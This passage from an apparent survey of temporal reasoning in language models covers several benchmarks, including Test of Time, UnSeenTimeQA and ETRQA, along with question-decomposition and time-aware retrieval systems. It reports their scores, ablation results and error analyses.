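| Complete (every entity linked to every other) | 620 | 42.1% |

Fatemi and colleagues argue that the shape of the network matters as well as its size, because scores were one point higher on the longer block-model prompts than on the Erdős–Rényi ones. With only 80 distinct questions for each kind of network, that gap could easily be chance. The 11-point gap between the Wikidata extracts and the star networks is less likely to be chance. The two have similar numbers of facts, and the extracts may be easier because real careers overlap in more regular ways than random ones.

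The order of the facts also affected the scores, though it does not change the correct answers. With the facts shuffled, the five models averaged 58.8%. Sorting them by start date and then by relation raised this only to 59.6%. Sorting them first by the entity after "of", and then by start date, raised it to 72.0%. For the Iraq question, this would mean listing all the visits to Iraq together, in date order.

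Claude 3 Sonnet gained most, from 45.7% to 73.6%, and GPT-4 gained only two points. Sorting the facts by date helped little on its own, so much of the difficulty must lie in gathering the relevant facts from a long list. A search system can choose the order in which it gives facts to the model, and in *Plan of Knowledge* Qian and colleagues test whether the order matters by shuffling the facts their system retrieves.

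### Calculating with dates

The other half of *Test of Time* has 1,850 arithmetic questions, which a program generated from templates that 15 annotators helped write. The models averaged 86.2% on time zones, 68.7% on adding or subtracting a period and 57.3% on putting dates in order. The ordering questions mix date formats and include years BC, where the larger number is the earlier year.

Questions about the length of a period were by far the hardest, at 15.4%. One of them gives Stella's date of birth as 16 December 1999 and William's as 3 October 2000, and asks how old Stella was, in days, when William was 400 days old. There are 292 days between the births, including 29 February 2000, so the answer is 692. A model that leaves out the leap day answers 691. Fatemi and colleagues found that about 21% of GPT-4's wrong answers on such questions, and 25% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's, were within a day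 of the right one. Other errors came from counting in the wrong direction, as when a model gave four months instead of eight for the time from February to October.

Abbood, Meng and Collier (2025) argue in *Time to Revisit Exact Match* that exact-match scoring cannot distinguish small errors of this kind from large ones. They propose scoring such answers as numerical estimates.

These results matter more for questions that require counting days, such as the one in TNR on which GPT-5 made a mistake, than for questions like the Iraq one, which only requires a model to compare three or four dates.

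*Test of Time* treats logic and arithmetic as two separate skills. Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, tested that assumption by training six small models on one kind of question and measuring whether they improved on the same kind in another test. Accuracy rose by 6.8 to 23.1 points on the test used for training, but changed by between −3.2 and +1.1 points on the other. If there were a general skill of ordering events, training on it should have helped on both tests.

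Abbood and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate how much numerical reasoning each question requires. It gave a high rating to 679 questions in the logic half of *Test of Time* and 41 in the arithmetic half, partly because counting events and measuring durations both involve arithmetic. The logic and arithmetic labels are therefore a poor guide to which skill a model lacks. The models had only 3 to 12 billion parameters and were trained briefly, so larger models might transfer more of what they learn.

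### Adding up a chain of events

*UnSeenTimeQA* uses invented delivery schedules so that models can't rely on real-world knowledge. Trucks and aeroplanes move packages between numbered locations, and every question is about where a package is at a given time. There are 10 schedules of 25 to 33 events each, and 10,800 questions. Some questions add an offset ("2 hours before 9:21 PM") or a delay to one of the events. The four difficulty levels differ only in the timing information given in the text.

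| Level | Timing given for each event | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Start and end | 93.7% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Medium | Start and duration | 92.9% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Hard, serial | Duration only, one event at a time | 49.8% | 38.4% | 93.3% |
| Hard, parallel | Duration only, some events at the same time | 42.9% | 39.7% | 84.4% |

The human scores come from three people who answered 15 questions at each level. GPT-4o scored almost as high at the medium level, which required a single addition, as at the easy one. Its score fell sharply when it had to add many durations in a row.

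In one hard question, loading a package onto an aeroplane takes 51 minutes, the flight takes 97, unloading takes 93, and loading the package onto a truck takes 34. If the first loading starts at 8:17 AM, where is the package at 12:27 PM? The plane lands at 10:45 and the unloading ends at 12:18, so at 12:27 workers are loading the package onto the truck. GPT-4o left out the unloading and calculated that the truck was loaded by 11:21, but at that time workers were still unloading the package from the plane.

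Small error rates add up over a chain like this. The questions involve 6 to 20 events, 13 on average. If a model handles each event correctly with probability $s$ and any slip spoils the answer, then

$$s^{13} \approx 0.498, \qquad s \approx 0.95$$

If GPT-4o mishandled only one event in twenty, it would get half of the serial questions wrong. This estimate is rough because some errors still leave the package in the right place, but it is consistent with the finding that GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions fell steadily as the number of events rose.

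Uddin and colleagues read 60 of GPT-4o's errors on the hard questions and sorted them by the first mistake in each. On the serial questions, 60% of the errors came from skipping an event, 25% from stopping too early and 15% from inventing an event. On the parallel questions, 70% came from treating simultaneous events as sequential. For example, if two packages are loaded onto a truck at the same time, the truck leaves when the slower loading ends, but GPT-4o added the two loading times.

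Overlapping events caused some errors, but fewer than the hand-sorting suggests. They mostly changed which mistakes the models made. GPT-4o scored 7 points lower on parallel questions than on serial ones, while Llama 3.1 70B scored 1 point higher.

### Questions that combine conditions

Several researchers have suggested that models fail when a question combines "first" and "after", though each is simple on its own. *ETRQA* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best data on this. The team took the histories of people and organisations from Wikidata, replaced the names with codes, and generated about 160,000 questions that combine conditions systematically, such as "What was the first position E1 held after 2002?"

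The table lists the scores of Llama 3.3 70B when it was given worked examples and wrote out its steps. The rows show how the question limits the time, and the columns show what the model must then compare.

| Time limit in the question | No comparison | Which came first, second or last | Which lasted longest or shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.9% | 67.0% |
| A stated date ("after 2002") | 82.9% | 84.2% | 67.9% |
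| An anchor event | 82.3% | 82.0% | 63.8% |
| A calculated date ("during the 2 years before 2002") | 75.6% | 73.6% | 58.3% |

The Iraq question belongs in the third row, which covers questions with a selection word such as "first". Llama scored 82.0% on these questions and 82.3% on questions with an anchor event but nothing to compare, so adding "first" to "after" made almost no difference. Scores were lower on questions that involved the length of a period, whether or not they combined two conditions.

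Luo and colleagues report a gap of 13.1 points between simple and compound questions, but they compare the best score on each type, and those two scores come from different models. For the Llama model in the table, the gap is 5.5 points, most of it from questions about duration.

Combining conditions did lower the score of a version of the same model trained on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, from 90.3% on questions with an anchor event to 82.2% on questions that also had a selection word. On duration questions, this model often reached the limit of 2,048 tokens (word-sized or smaller pieces of text) that Luo and colleagues set for each response.

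Writing out the steps affected accuracy far more than the number of conditions did. On questions with an anchor and a selection word, Llama 3.3 70B got 52.6% right when it had to answer at once and 80.0% when it wrote its reasoning first. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse with written reasoning, unless it also saw examples. *ChronoSense* (2025), which tests relations such as overlap between periods, also found that examples and written steps help, most of all with arithmetic.

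Llama's 82% on *ETRQA* looks high for an older model compared with the results in *Test of Time*. This is probably because each *ETRQA* prompt contains only the history the question is about, so the model does not have to pick a few relevant facts out of hundreds.

*TIME* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) arranges 38,522 questions in three levels. The first covers extracting dates, calculating periods and comparing two events. The second includes questions such as what Mauro Morelli's second job was, and the third covers overlapping jobs, full timelines and "what if" questions. The part of the test based on news articles depends on a search, so its scores also reflect search quality. In the part based on Wikidata, the text supplies the facts.

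On a hand-checked sample of that part, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 93.3% on putting two events in order, 52.6% on finding an item by its position, such as a person's second job, and 33.3% on arranging a whole timeline. Higher-level tasks are not always harder, since o3-mini scored 49.2% on calculating the time between two dates, a first-level task, and 82.2% on second-level questions with a stated period. Scoring also differs between tasks. A timeline counts only if every event is in the right place, while most other answers earn partial credit. The sample has about 30 questions per task, so one question is worth about three percentage points.

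Models that reason at length before answering did better at ordering events, but not always at matching them to their times. On long conversations, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 24.4 points higher than the ordinary version at comparing two events, but 12.5 points lower at matching events to times. Wei and colleagues attribute the lower score to overthinking, in which the model makes an early mistake about a date and then repeats its reasoning without correcting it.

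### Days, months and the way models split dates

Luo and colleagues also found that more precise dates lowered scores. The Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 89.8% when dates were given as years, 80.2% when they included months and 76.3% when they included days. They suggest that day-level questions require knowing the lengths of months and when leap years fall.

That applies to calculating periods, but a "first after" question only requires comparing dates. The comparison is also uneven, because Wikidata records some kinds of events to the day and others only to the year, so the three groups contain different events. The ordinary Llama 3.3 scored about the same on months (75.1%) as on days (75.7%). GPT-4o answered nearly 94% of the easy questions correctly in *UnSeenTimeQA*, which gives times to the minute. Fine units of time by themselves are therefore unlikely to be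 the main problem.

Another suggested cause is the way dates are split up before the model processes them. A program called a tokeniser cuts text into pieces called tokens. Google's Gemma 3 receives "2034" as four separate digits. *Date Fragments* (2025) argued that splitting a date this way hides the connection between its day, month and year.

Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared this explanation with a rival one. They translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa, wrote each version in four date formats, and gave the resulting 15,000 questions to 20 models. They also calculated a fragmentation score for each tokeniser, from 0 (every date split cleanly into year, month and day) to 1.

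The rival explanation is about how a model represents years internally. Bhatia and colleagues fitted a simple linear formula to recover the year from the numbers inside a model as it processed a date. If the formula works well, those numbers place the years in order, roughly along a line, which could make it easier for the model to tell which of two dates is earlier.

| Language | Correlation of date-arithmetic score with fragmentation | Correlation of overall score with ordered representation |
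|---|---|---|
| English | −0.17 | 0.77 |
| Arabic | −0.89 | 0.34 |
| Hausa | −0.97 | 0.10 |

In English, how a model's tokeniser split dates was almost unrelated to its score, and an ordered representation of years went with better results. In Hausa, it was the other way round. *Date Fragments* suggested that the English result arises because models learn to join the pieces back together. Bhatia and colleagues think models learn this from the large amount of English text in their training data.

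Fragmentation cannot explain why models do worse in Hausa than in English, because all the tokenisers tested split ordinary Hausa dates less than English ones. It can explain only why some models do worse than others in Hausa. The results are correlations, they cover only two languages with little training text, and the models had to answer without writing out any steps. GPT-4o also scored lower in English (54.3%) than in Arabic (71.3%) on the same questions, which neither explanation predicts. In English tests such as MultiTQ, date splitting is probably a minor cause of error at most.

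### Scores for newer models

Most of these scores come from models of 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. Nobody appears to have published scores for the leading models of 2026 on *Test of Time* or *UnSeenTimeQA*. Abbood and colleagues trained small models on *Test of Time* in 2026, and Bhatia and colleagues took a third of their questions from it, but the strongest model either group tested was GPT-4o.

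GPT-5's score on TNR, the closest recent result, suggests that models now have much less trouble ordering a short list of supplied facts. TNR prompts contain 20 facts, while those in *Test of Time* contain 223 on average, and the older models did worst on the longest lists. It is not yet known whether a 2026 model would still lose track of facts in a list of 600.

### Whether the written steps produce the answer

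Panas and colleagues (2025), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of LLM Reasoning*, found evidence that a model's written reasoning does not always lead to its answer, even when the answer is right. They started from a two-step method that Xiong, Payani and colleagues (2024) had trained models to use in *Large Language Models Can Learn Temporal Reasoning*. The model first turns a story into a timeline of events, then answers the question from the timeline.

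Panas and colleagues expected errors in both steps. To remove those in the second, they replaced the model for that step with a program that applies exact rules about periods. The rules drew on Allen's interval algebra, which defines the 13 ways two periods can relate, such as "before", "overlaps" and "during". The program makes no logical mistakes, but it scored no higher than the model.

One explanation is that errors in the timelines limit accuracy. If the first step gets a date wrong, even perfect reasoning leads to a wrong answer. This fits the results of an older test, *TimeBench* (2023), where models did much worse when they had to find dated facts in a text than when they were given the facts.

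But the model also made reasoning errors that the program avoided, so it must have gained points elsewhere. Panas and colleagues found that it gained them by guessing, reaching the right answer to some questions by a shortcut. Suppose the timeline wrongly dates the Danish visit to 7 January. The program follows the timeline and answers Obama, whose next visit was on 8 January. A model might still give the correct answer, Jack Straw, because it ignored its own timeline. The effect on the scores was small, but equal scores did not reflect equally sound reasoning.

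Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs*, checked the written steps directly. They generated 1,200 puzzles from Allen's 13 relations. A puzzle states how some events relate to each other, and the model has to work out a relation that the text leaves unstated. If A is before B and B is before C, for example, then A is before C. They set the difficulty by a formula,

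$$D = n^{1.75} \times \bar{w}$$

where $n$ is the number of events and $\bar{w}$ is the average difficulty of the stated relations, from 0.8 for "equals" to 2.0 for "overlaps". With an average mix of relations, three events give a difficulty of 10 and ten events give 82. The formula predicted the results well, as the accuracy of eight reasoning models fell almost in step with it (a correlation of about −0.96).

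A program then checked every step the models wrote against the puzzle's logic. Mid-sized models often gave the right answer after invalid steps, and Zhou and colleagues put the rate of this "spurious guessing" at about 28%. Smaller models sometimes wrote valid steps and then gave a wrong answer.

A model may make a mistake in one line and correct it in another, so an invalid step does not prove that the written reasoning played no part in the answer. Written reasoning clearly does affect answers in general, since it raised Llama 3.3's score on *ETRQA*'s anchor questions by 27 points. The most advanced models in Zhou and colleagues' test wrote valid steps, but their main problem was that on the hardest puzzles the chains grew so long that the models ran out of space before reaching an answer.

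## Splitting the question into steps: methods and removal experiments

A model that writes out its reasoning chooses its own steps and can leave one out, such as the step that applies "after". Decomposition systems set the steps before the model starts to answer and run a new search for each step that needs a fact. *Plan of Knowledge* and *RTQA*, both from 2025, do this in different ways, and both report how far scores fall without the splitting.

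### A plan made from three operations

In *Plan of Knowledge*, Qian and colleagues first send the question to GPT-4o with an instruction to break it into steps. Each step must use one of three operations. Retrieve searches the database, Rank sorts the facts by date, and Reason draws a conclusion from the sorted facts. A later step can refer to an earlier result by a label such as "[answer 1]". The instruction includes one worked example, for the question "Who investigated China first after Segolene Royal?"

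| Step | Operation | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieve | Find when Segolene Royal investigated China |
| 2 | Retrieve | Find who investigated China after the date from step 1 |
| 3 | Rank | Sort these facts by date |
| 4 | Reason | Pick the first among the results of step 2 |

The plan follows almost the same steps as solving the Iraq question by hand. GPT-4o is given no facts while it plans, so it has to leave a blank for the date, which the search fills in. A smaller model, Llama 2 7B, then reasons over 20 retrieved facts per question. Qian and colleagues trained it on a fifth of MultiTQ's training questions.

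One of their published cases is the question "After Okada Katsuya, who wish to visit Cambodia first?" The first search returns 2 October 2009. The system then looks for later events involving Cambodia, sorts them from earliest to latest, and answers "Foreign Affairs (South Korea)", which matches the reference answer. GPT-4o without the plan listed South Korea, Thailand and Foreign Affairs (South Korea) without choosing among them.

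The question is about wishing to visit Cambodia, but step 1 of the plan looks for the date on which Okada visited. ICEWS records an expressed intention and an actual visit as separate events, so a minister who announces a trip in September and travels in October has two dates. Using the visit instead of the wish did no harm here, but on another question it could move the anchor by weeks.

Another question asks who held a position in the 4th United States Congress and was Secretary of State during Andrew Jackson's presidency. The system finds Jackson's dates, then four secretaries of state, and keeps Martin Van Buren, Edward Livingston and Louis McLane. These three match the reference answer, but only Livingston sat in the 4th Congress, which ran from 1795 to 1797. The steps are sound and the mistake is probably in the data, so changing the plan would not correct it.

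### A tree of sub-questions

In *RTQA*, Gong and colleagues let GPT-4o mini write its sub-questions freely after it reads five to ten handmade examples for the type of question it is splitting. Under the instruction, the model must keep the question whole if a date follows "before" or "after", and must first ask for the date if a name follows.

The result is a tree with the original question at the top. A program solves it from the bottom up, and DeepSeek-V3 answers each sub-question from retrieved facts. Later sub-questions contain placeholders for earlier answers, so "Who visited China before #1?" becomes "Who visited China before 2009-05-12?" once the first answer is known.

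Any question with sub-questions gets two answers, one from its sub-questions and one from a direct search for the whole question. The model is then prompted to choose between them. Gong and colleagues give a full example for "Before Georgios Papandreou, who was the last to visit China?"

| Step | Answer |
|---|---|
| When did Papandreou visit China? | 12 May 2009 |
| Who visited China before 12 May 2009? | Stephen Bosworth (8 May), Wen Jiabao (8 May), France (7 May), Bosworth (11 March) |
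| Who was the last among them? | Bosworth and Wen Jiabao |
| The whole question, answered directly | Aristovoulos Spiliotopoulos (1 April 2008) |
| Final choice | Bosworth and Wen Jiabao |

The reference answer is Wen Jiabao. The direct approach failed because most of the facts it found were about Papandreou's trips to France. Using sub-questions worked much better, but in the second step the model left a 9 May visit by Wen off its list. That visit was among the facts it was given and would have made him the only latest visitor.

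The first step also has a problem, because its search returned only the visit of 12 May 2009, while searches for other steps found visits by Papandreou on 30 June 2006 and 12 June 2009. Using either of those dates would probably lead to a different answer. Gong and colleagues present the example as a success, and a lenient scorer would count it as one because the answer includes Wen's name.

### Scores without the splitting

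Both teams then ran their systems on MultiTQ without the splitting step, as did Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) with a third system, *MemoTime*. *MemoTime* also builds a tree of sub-questions, but works through it from the top down. After each search, the model judges whether the facts are sufficient. If they are not, it searches again, rewords the sub-question or splits it further. The system also stores the steps it has solved and shows the model similar ones as examples.

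| System | Single, with splitting | Single, without | Multiple, with splitting | Multiple, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Plan of Knowledge* | 92.9% | 91.1% | 40.9% | 22.2% |
| *RTQA* | 90.2% | 89.0% | 42.4% | 21.4% |
| *MemoTime* (with GPT-4o mini) | 73.0% | 72.6% | 40.3% | 19.3% |

All three systems lose about half their score on Multiple questions and hardly anything on Single ones. They use different models and different searches, so their similar results are good evidence that splitting helps when a question combines conditions.

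The small loss on Single questions does not mean that anchor events are easy. Many Single questions have no anchor event, and the rest often accept several answers, so a system that ignores the anchor's date may still give a correct one. For two of Gong and colleagues' reduced versions, the overall score is about a point higher than the Single and Multiple scores would produce, so a difference of a point or two means little.

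Without its plan, *Plan of Knowledge* searches only once, using the original question, so it has no anchor date to search with. The answering model then loses both the order of the steps and some of the facts it needs, so removing the plan does not show why splitting the question helps.

A further experiment suggests that the facts matter more. Qian and colleagues kept the plan and the search but changed the model that reads the results. On Multiple questions, the trained Llama scored 40.9%, Llama 2 7B without extra training 39.5%, Qwen3-8B 36.6% and GPT-4o 39.6%. (The paper swaps the Single and Multiple columns for these rows, as the overall scores show.) GPT-4o is far better than Llama 2 7B at handling "first" and "after", so it should have scored much higher if that were the limit. The limit more likely comes from the plans, the search and MultiTQ's reference answers, which all four systems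 share.

The losses from different removals also can't be added together. Without its store of solved steps, *MemoTime* scored 26.1% on Multiple questions, a loss of 14.2 points. Without its tree, it lost 21.0 points. These losses add up to 35.2 of the full system's 40.3 points, but the two parts overlap, because the store supplies examples of how to split a question. Each removal measures how much worse the rest of the system performs without that part.

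The extra steps add time. *Plan of Knowledge* makes one call to an outside model per question and takes 2.3 seconds, while *RTQA* makes about four calls and takes 3.6 seconds. *MemoTime* averages almost nine calls and 43 seconds, and nearly 12 calls and 58 seconds on "after first" questions.

### Shuffling the ranked facts

Qian and colleagues also tested the Rank operation by giving the model the same facts in random order. This is a cleaner experiment than removing the plan, because it takes nothing out of the prompt. The score on Multiple questions fell from 40.9% to 34.1%, and on Single questions from 92.9% to 92.3%.

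In *Test of Time*, by contrast, sorting facts by date hardly helped unless the sort also grouped them by entity. The difference makes sense, because *Plan of Knowledge* has already searched for the relevant events and the model only has to compare their dates. Part of the loss from shuffling may also come from training. If Llama 2 7B learned from facts in date order, a shuffled list was unfamiliar input, and a model without that training might lose less.

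On TimeQuestions, shuffling the facts in the plan lowered the overall score from 83.2% to 81.1%. The score on questions with an implicit date fell by 14.7 points, from 85.3% to 70.6%, or about 43 of the 292 such questions in the test. Ordinal questions, such as those with "first", fell by only 2.5 points, although Qian and colleagues say that shuffling mainly hurt these. Removing the whole plan lowered the implicit-date score only to 79.1%. Shuffling probably did more harm than removing the plan because the trained model had come to rely on the order of the facts as a cue.

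### Sub-questions that miss the point

The most direct objection to decomposition is that a model can split a question badly. Qian and colleagues say that a model splitting questions freely sometimes produces sub-questions unrelated to the original, and they designed their three operations to prevent this. Gong and colleagues list illogical or unworkable sub-questions among their own system's errors, but do not say how many there were.

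*PRISM* (2025), which describes a system for general multi-step questions, examined 100 failures and traced only 8% of them to bad splitting, such as sub-questions that were too fine-grained. The questions were not specifically about time, and the system passed on the original question along with the sub-questions, which limits the damage a bad split can do. Still, the figure suggests that most failures happen after the split.

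A split can also have too many or too few parts. *From Query to Logic* (2025) compares the number of sub-questions its system wrote with the number of facts each question required. The system scored 0.408 on F1, a measure of overlap with the reference answer, when it wrote one sub-question too few, 0.479 when it wrote the exact number, and 0.686 when it wrote one too many. The paper concludes that a redundant step does much less harm than a missing one. That is plausible, but the system chose how many sub-questions to write and may have written more for easier questions, which could explain why an unnecessary step scored so much higher than the exact number.

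Questions that are already specific may be better left whole. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) warns that splitting them can add noise or pull the search away from their meaning. The *RTQA* results show a small effect of this kind. Its score on questions whose answer is a date rose from 94.2% to 95.8% without the splitting step.

One solution is to split the question only when necessary. In *Hi-Q* (Kim, Park and Han, 2026), the system first tries to answer the question from retrieved text. If the text does not contain the answer, the system splits the question in two and repeats the test on each half, starting with the one that the other depends on. Before the system works on the halves, a separate step checks whether together they still mean the same as the original. If they do not, the system tries once to repair them.

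The reasoning behind this is a comparison of costs. Let $p$ be the probability that the text found so far does not settle the question, $A$ the cost of splitting unnecessarily and $B$ the cost of stopping too soon. Splitting is the better choice when

$$pB \ge (1-p)A, \quad \text{that is, when } p \ge \frac{A}{A+B}$$

Splitting every question lowered *Hi-Q*'s score by 3.4 points, and never splitting lowered it by 9.7. Using these averages as rough estimates of $A$ and $B$ gives a threshold of about 0.26, so a system should sometimes split even when the text probably answers the question. The two figures come from different samples of general questions, and a time question with an unstated date may have an even lower threshold.

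Even a correct split does not always help. In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,433 multi-step questions to answer from memory, using splits the researchers had checked by hand. On the test set MuSiQue, Llama 3.3 70B's score rose from 24.5% to 34.0% when it saw all the sub-questions at once, and to 31.2% when it answered them one at a time. GPT-5.1's score barely changed when it saw them all at once (53.9% to 54.3%) and fell to 46.1% when it answered them one at a time.

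Bad splitting cannot explain that fall. When GPT-5.1 answered one sub-question at a time, it was given neither the original question nor the other steps, so it lacked context that might have helped it choose the right person or place. It also ran with a reasoning setting on, and was probably already splitting the questions by itself.

The removal experiments on MultiTQ used older or smaller models, so they may overstate how much a current model needs to be given a plan. But however capable the model is, a system that searches still has to know the date of the Danish visit before it can search for later visits.

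### One wrong date

Splitting a question into steps also creates new places for errors. In Gong and colleagues' example about Stalin and Churchill, the program put the wrong year for the end of Stalin's rule, 1929 instead of 1953, into the next sub-question. The answer to that sub-question was correct for 1929 but not for the year the original question required. Later steps could not detect the mistake because they received only the date, not how the model had found it.

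The arithmetic looks discouraging. If each of three steps is right 90% of the time, the errors are independent and any error spoils the answer, then the chance of a right answer is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

So three fairly reliable steps give a wrong answer more than a quarter of the time. For a model to get three-step questions right 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 96.5% of the time.

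Errors are often not independent, though. A question about an obscure official may be hard at every step, while a question about a president is easy at every step. Suppose that for 80% of questions every step always succeeds, and for the other 20% each step succeeds half the time. Each step is still right 90% of the time on average, but the chance that all three are right is

$$0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5^3 = 0.825$$

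Errors can also be linked in the other direction. A model may choose the latest event correctly from a clean list of three but fail on the long list that the previous step produces, so its 90% accuracy in a separate test overstates its accuracy in the chain. If three steps each fail 10% of the time in the chain, they can cause errors on at most 30% of questions, even if their failures never coincide. All three steps are therefore right on 70% to 90% of questions. Independent errors would give about 73%, close to the bottom of that range.

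Not every error makes the answer wrong. For example, a date for the Danish visit that is one day too early still leads to Jack Straw. Slightly wrong dates are most likely to change the answer when events are close together, as in a database that records several visits a week.

Compounding on this scale cannot explain the low scores on MultiTQ. *Plan of Knowledge* got 92.9% of Single questions right. Three steps at that accuracy would give about 80%, but it scored 40.9% on Multiple questions, which is what three equal steps would give if each succeeded 74% of the time. Some steps in a Multiple question must therefore be much harder than a typical Single question. The most likely candidate is the second search, which has to find the right event among all those that fit the relation, whereas a Single question can often be answered with any of several events.

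### Restricting the operations

One way to answer these objections is to give the model fewer decisions. *Plan of Knowledge* does this to a small degree by limiting each step to one of three operations, but the model still writes the text after each operation freely, as the plan for Okada shows. Qian and colleagues' removal experiment does not test this restriction, because it compared their plan with no plan rather than with unrestricted sub-questions. *RTQA*, which has no such restriction, scored about the same on Multiple questions (42.4% against 40.9%), although with different models.

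*SCoP* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes much further. The model only translates the question into a fixed form, and ordinary code does the filtering and sorting. For the Iraq question, the form would contain the following entries.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Anchor event | Danish Ministry, visit, Iraq |
| Event to find | ?, visit, Iraq |
| Time condition | after the anchor event |
| Ranking | earliest first, one result |

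A further step matches the names to those in the database, and keeps the question's wording if it finds no reliable match. The code then looks up the anchor's date, collects every visit to Iraq and keeps only the later ones. For "first" and "last" it keeps three facts instead of one, to allow for ties, and the model gives the final answer from these. Here the model would receive Straw's visit and the next two, and could no longer answer "Evan", because Bayh's visit would not be on the list.

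The form also needs a rule for anchors with more than one date. Guo and colleagues keep an event if it meets the condition for at least one of the dates, so "after" means after the earliest date and "before" means before the latest. For the question about Jack Straw, who went to Iraq twice, this rule selects the January visit.

With Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model, *SCoP* scored 65.3% on Multiple questions and 82.5% overall. Removing the time conditions lowered the overall score by 37.6 points, to 44.9%. Multiple questions make up 29% of the test, so even a score of zero on them would account for only about 19 of those points. The conditions also handle stated dates, as in "on 19 January 2009", so without them the system fails on many Single questions. The removals in *Plan of Knowledge* and *RTQA* barely changed scores on Single questions.

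Guo and colleagues also tried other models on a sample of 5,000 questions. On the Multiple ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 82.2%, Gemini 3 Flash 77.8%, DeepSeek-V3 76.7% and Qwen2.5-14B 64.8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo came first even though it is the oldest of the four. Once code compares the dates, the model mainly has to interpret the question, which an old model can apparently do. DeepSeek-V3 also answered the sub-questions in *RTQA*, which reached 42.4% on the full test. The two systems search differently, so code accounts for only part of that gap.

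A drawback of exact rules is that a wrong entry in the form always leads to a wrong result. If the model writes "before" instead of "after", the code discards the right answer before a model reads the remaining facts. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can carry through.

They measured how often the right answer survived the filtering on a different test set, whose facts cover periods instead of single days. On its most complex questions, at least one correct answer remained after filtering 74.7% of the time, and the system answered 67.3% correctly. Most of its failures therefore probably happened before the model read the facts. A strict filter also removes the model's chance to guess the answer despite a wrong date, and such guessing helped the model in the experiment by Panas and colleagues.

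### A second route to the answer

The other approach is to accept that some steps will fail and keep an alternative answer. *RTQA* does this by also directly answering each question that has sub-questions. In the Stalin example, the direct search gave 1953, and Gong and colleagues credit the correct final result to comparing this answer with the one from the sub-questions. Without the comparison, the system's score on Multiple questions fell from 42.4% to 34.1%, while its score on Single questions stayed at about 90%.

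Much of that gain probably comes from cases where the sub-questions produced no answer, as when a search finds nothing, and the second route supplied one. The paper describes the comparison as a choice of the most plausible answer, but the prompt it prints requires the model to take the preferred source's answer unless it is "Unknown" or "Error", and only then move to the next. In the Papandreou example, the system kept the answer from the sub-questions and ignored the direct one, which suggests that the sub-questions come first. Under that rule, a confident "1929" from the sub-questions would stay even if the direct answer was different.

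How much a better choice could add depends on whether the two routes fail on the same questions. The direct route alone got 21.4% of Multiple questions right, and the sub-questions alone got 34.1%. If the failures were independent, at least one route would be right on

$$1 - (1 - 0.214)(1 - 0.341) \approx 0.482$$

of the questions, so even a perfect choice would raise the score from 42.4% to only about 48%. A question with a poorly recorded anchor is likely to defeat both routes, which would lower that ceiling.

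Madhwal and colleagues tested models that answer from memory, comparing each model's direct answer with the one it reached through sub-questions. When the two answers disagreed for the most advanced models, both were wrong 67% of the time, often because the model lacked a fact that both methods needed. Choosing between the answers could therefore give a correct one in at most the remaining third of these cases.

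They therefore use the disagreement as a reason to decline to answer. On the test set Bamboogle, this detected GPT-5.1's wrong answers better than asking the model whether it was sure, with an F1 score of 0.73 against 0.47. The F1 score combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that were justified. The method uses between five and six times as much text as a single direct answer.

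It also misses any error that both routes share. On another test set, CRAG, GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer both ways, and asking the model whether it was sure worked better (0.66 against 0.53).

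## Looking facts up by time: methods and removal experiments

Splitting a question into steps only helps if the search finds the right facts for each step. Most systems search by similarity of meaning, which works well for names and topics but badly for dates. Researchers have addressed this either by making the similarity search sensitive to dates or by looking events up in lists sorted by date.

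### Why similarity of meaning is not enough

A similarity search uses an embedding model, a program that turns a sentence into a list of several hundred numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The search compares the question's list with the list for every fact in the database and returns the closest matches.

In *RTQA*, Gong and colleagues list 25 facts that such a search returned for the sub-question "Who visited China before 2009-05-12?" Four date from before 12 May, four from that day and 17 from after it. All 25 are from 2009, although the database covers eleven years, so the date in the question influenced the search, but the word "before" had no visible effect.

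A similarity score measures how close two things are, not which comes first, so 11 May and 13 May are equally close to 12 May. *TEMPS* (Hassani, Romero and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with periods. A passage about the year 2020 can help with a question about one day in that year, but a passage about one day helps much less with a question about the whole year. The usual similarity measure gives both pairs the same score because it does not depend on which text is the question.

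Questions with an anchor event are also harder because one search has to find facts for two steps. The question about Stalin and Churchill needs the fact that Stalin led the Soviet Union until 1953, but that fact shares little with the question except Stalin's name, so a search could easily return Churchill's jobs instead.

In Gong and colleagues' example about the last visitor to China before Georgios Papandreou, the search made the opposite mistake. Of the 26 facts they print for the whole question, 23 mention Papandreou. The other three are visits to China by Antanas Valionis, Aristovoulos Spiliotopoulos and Nicos Anastasiades. The last two are Greek and Greek Cypriot politicians, so the search may have picked them because their names resemble Papandreou's.

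### Training the search on wrong dates

In *Plan of Knowledge*, Qian and colleagues keep the similarity search but train its embedding model to take dates into account. They first write every fact as a short sentence that ends with its date. They then pair each training question, such as "Who visited Iraq on 6 January 2006?", with the correct fact and three altered versions of it.

| Version | Made-up example |
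|---|---|
| Correct | Jack Straw, visit, Iraq, at 2006-01-06 |
| Wrong date | Jack Straw, visit, Iraq, at 2009-03-12 |
| Wrong relation | Jack Straw, criticise, Iraq, at 2006-01-06 |
| Wrong name and date | Evan Bayh, visit, Iraq, at 2009-03-12 |

Training raises the question's similarity to the correct fact, $s^+$, and lowers its similarity to the wrong ones, $s^-$, by reducing the quantity

$$-\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum e^{s^-/\tau}}$$

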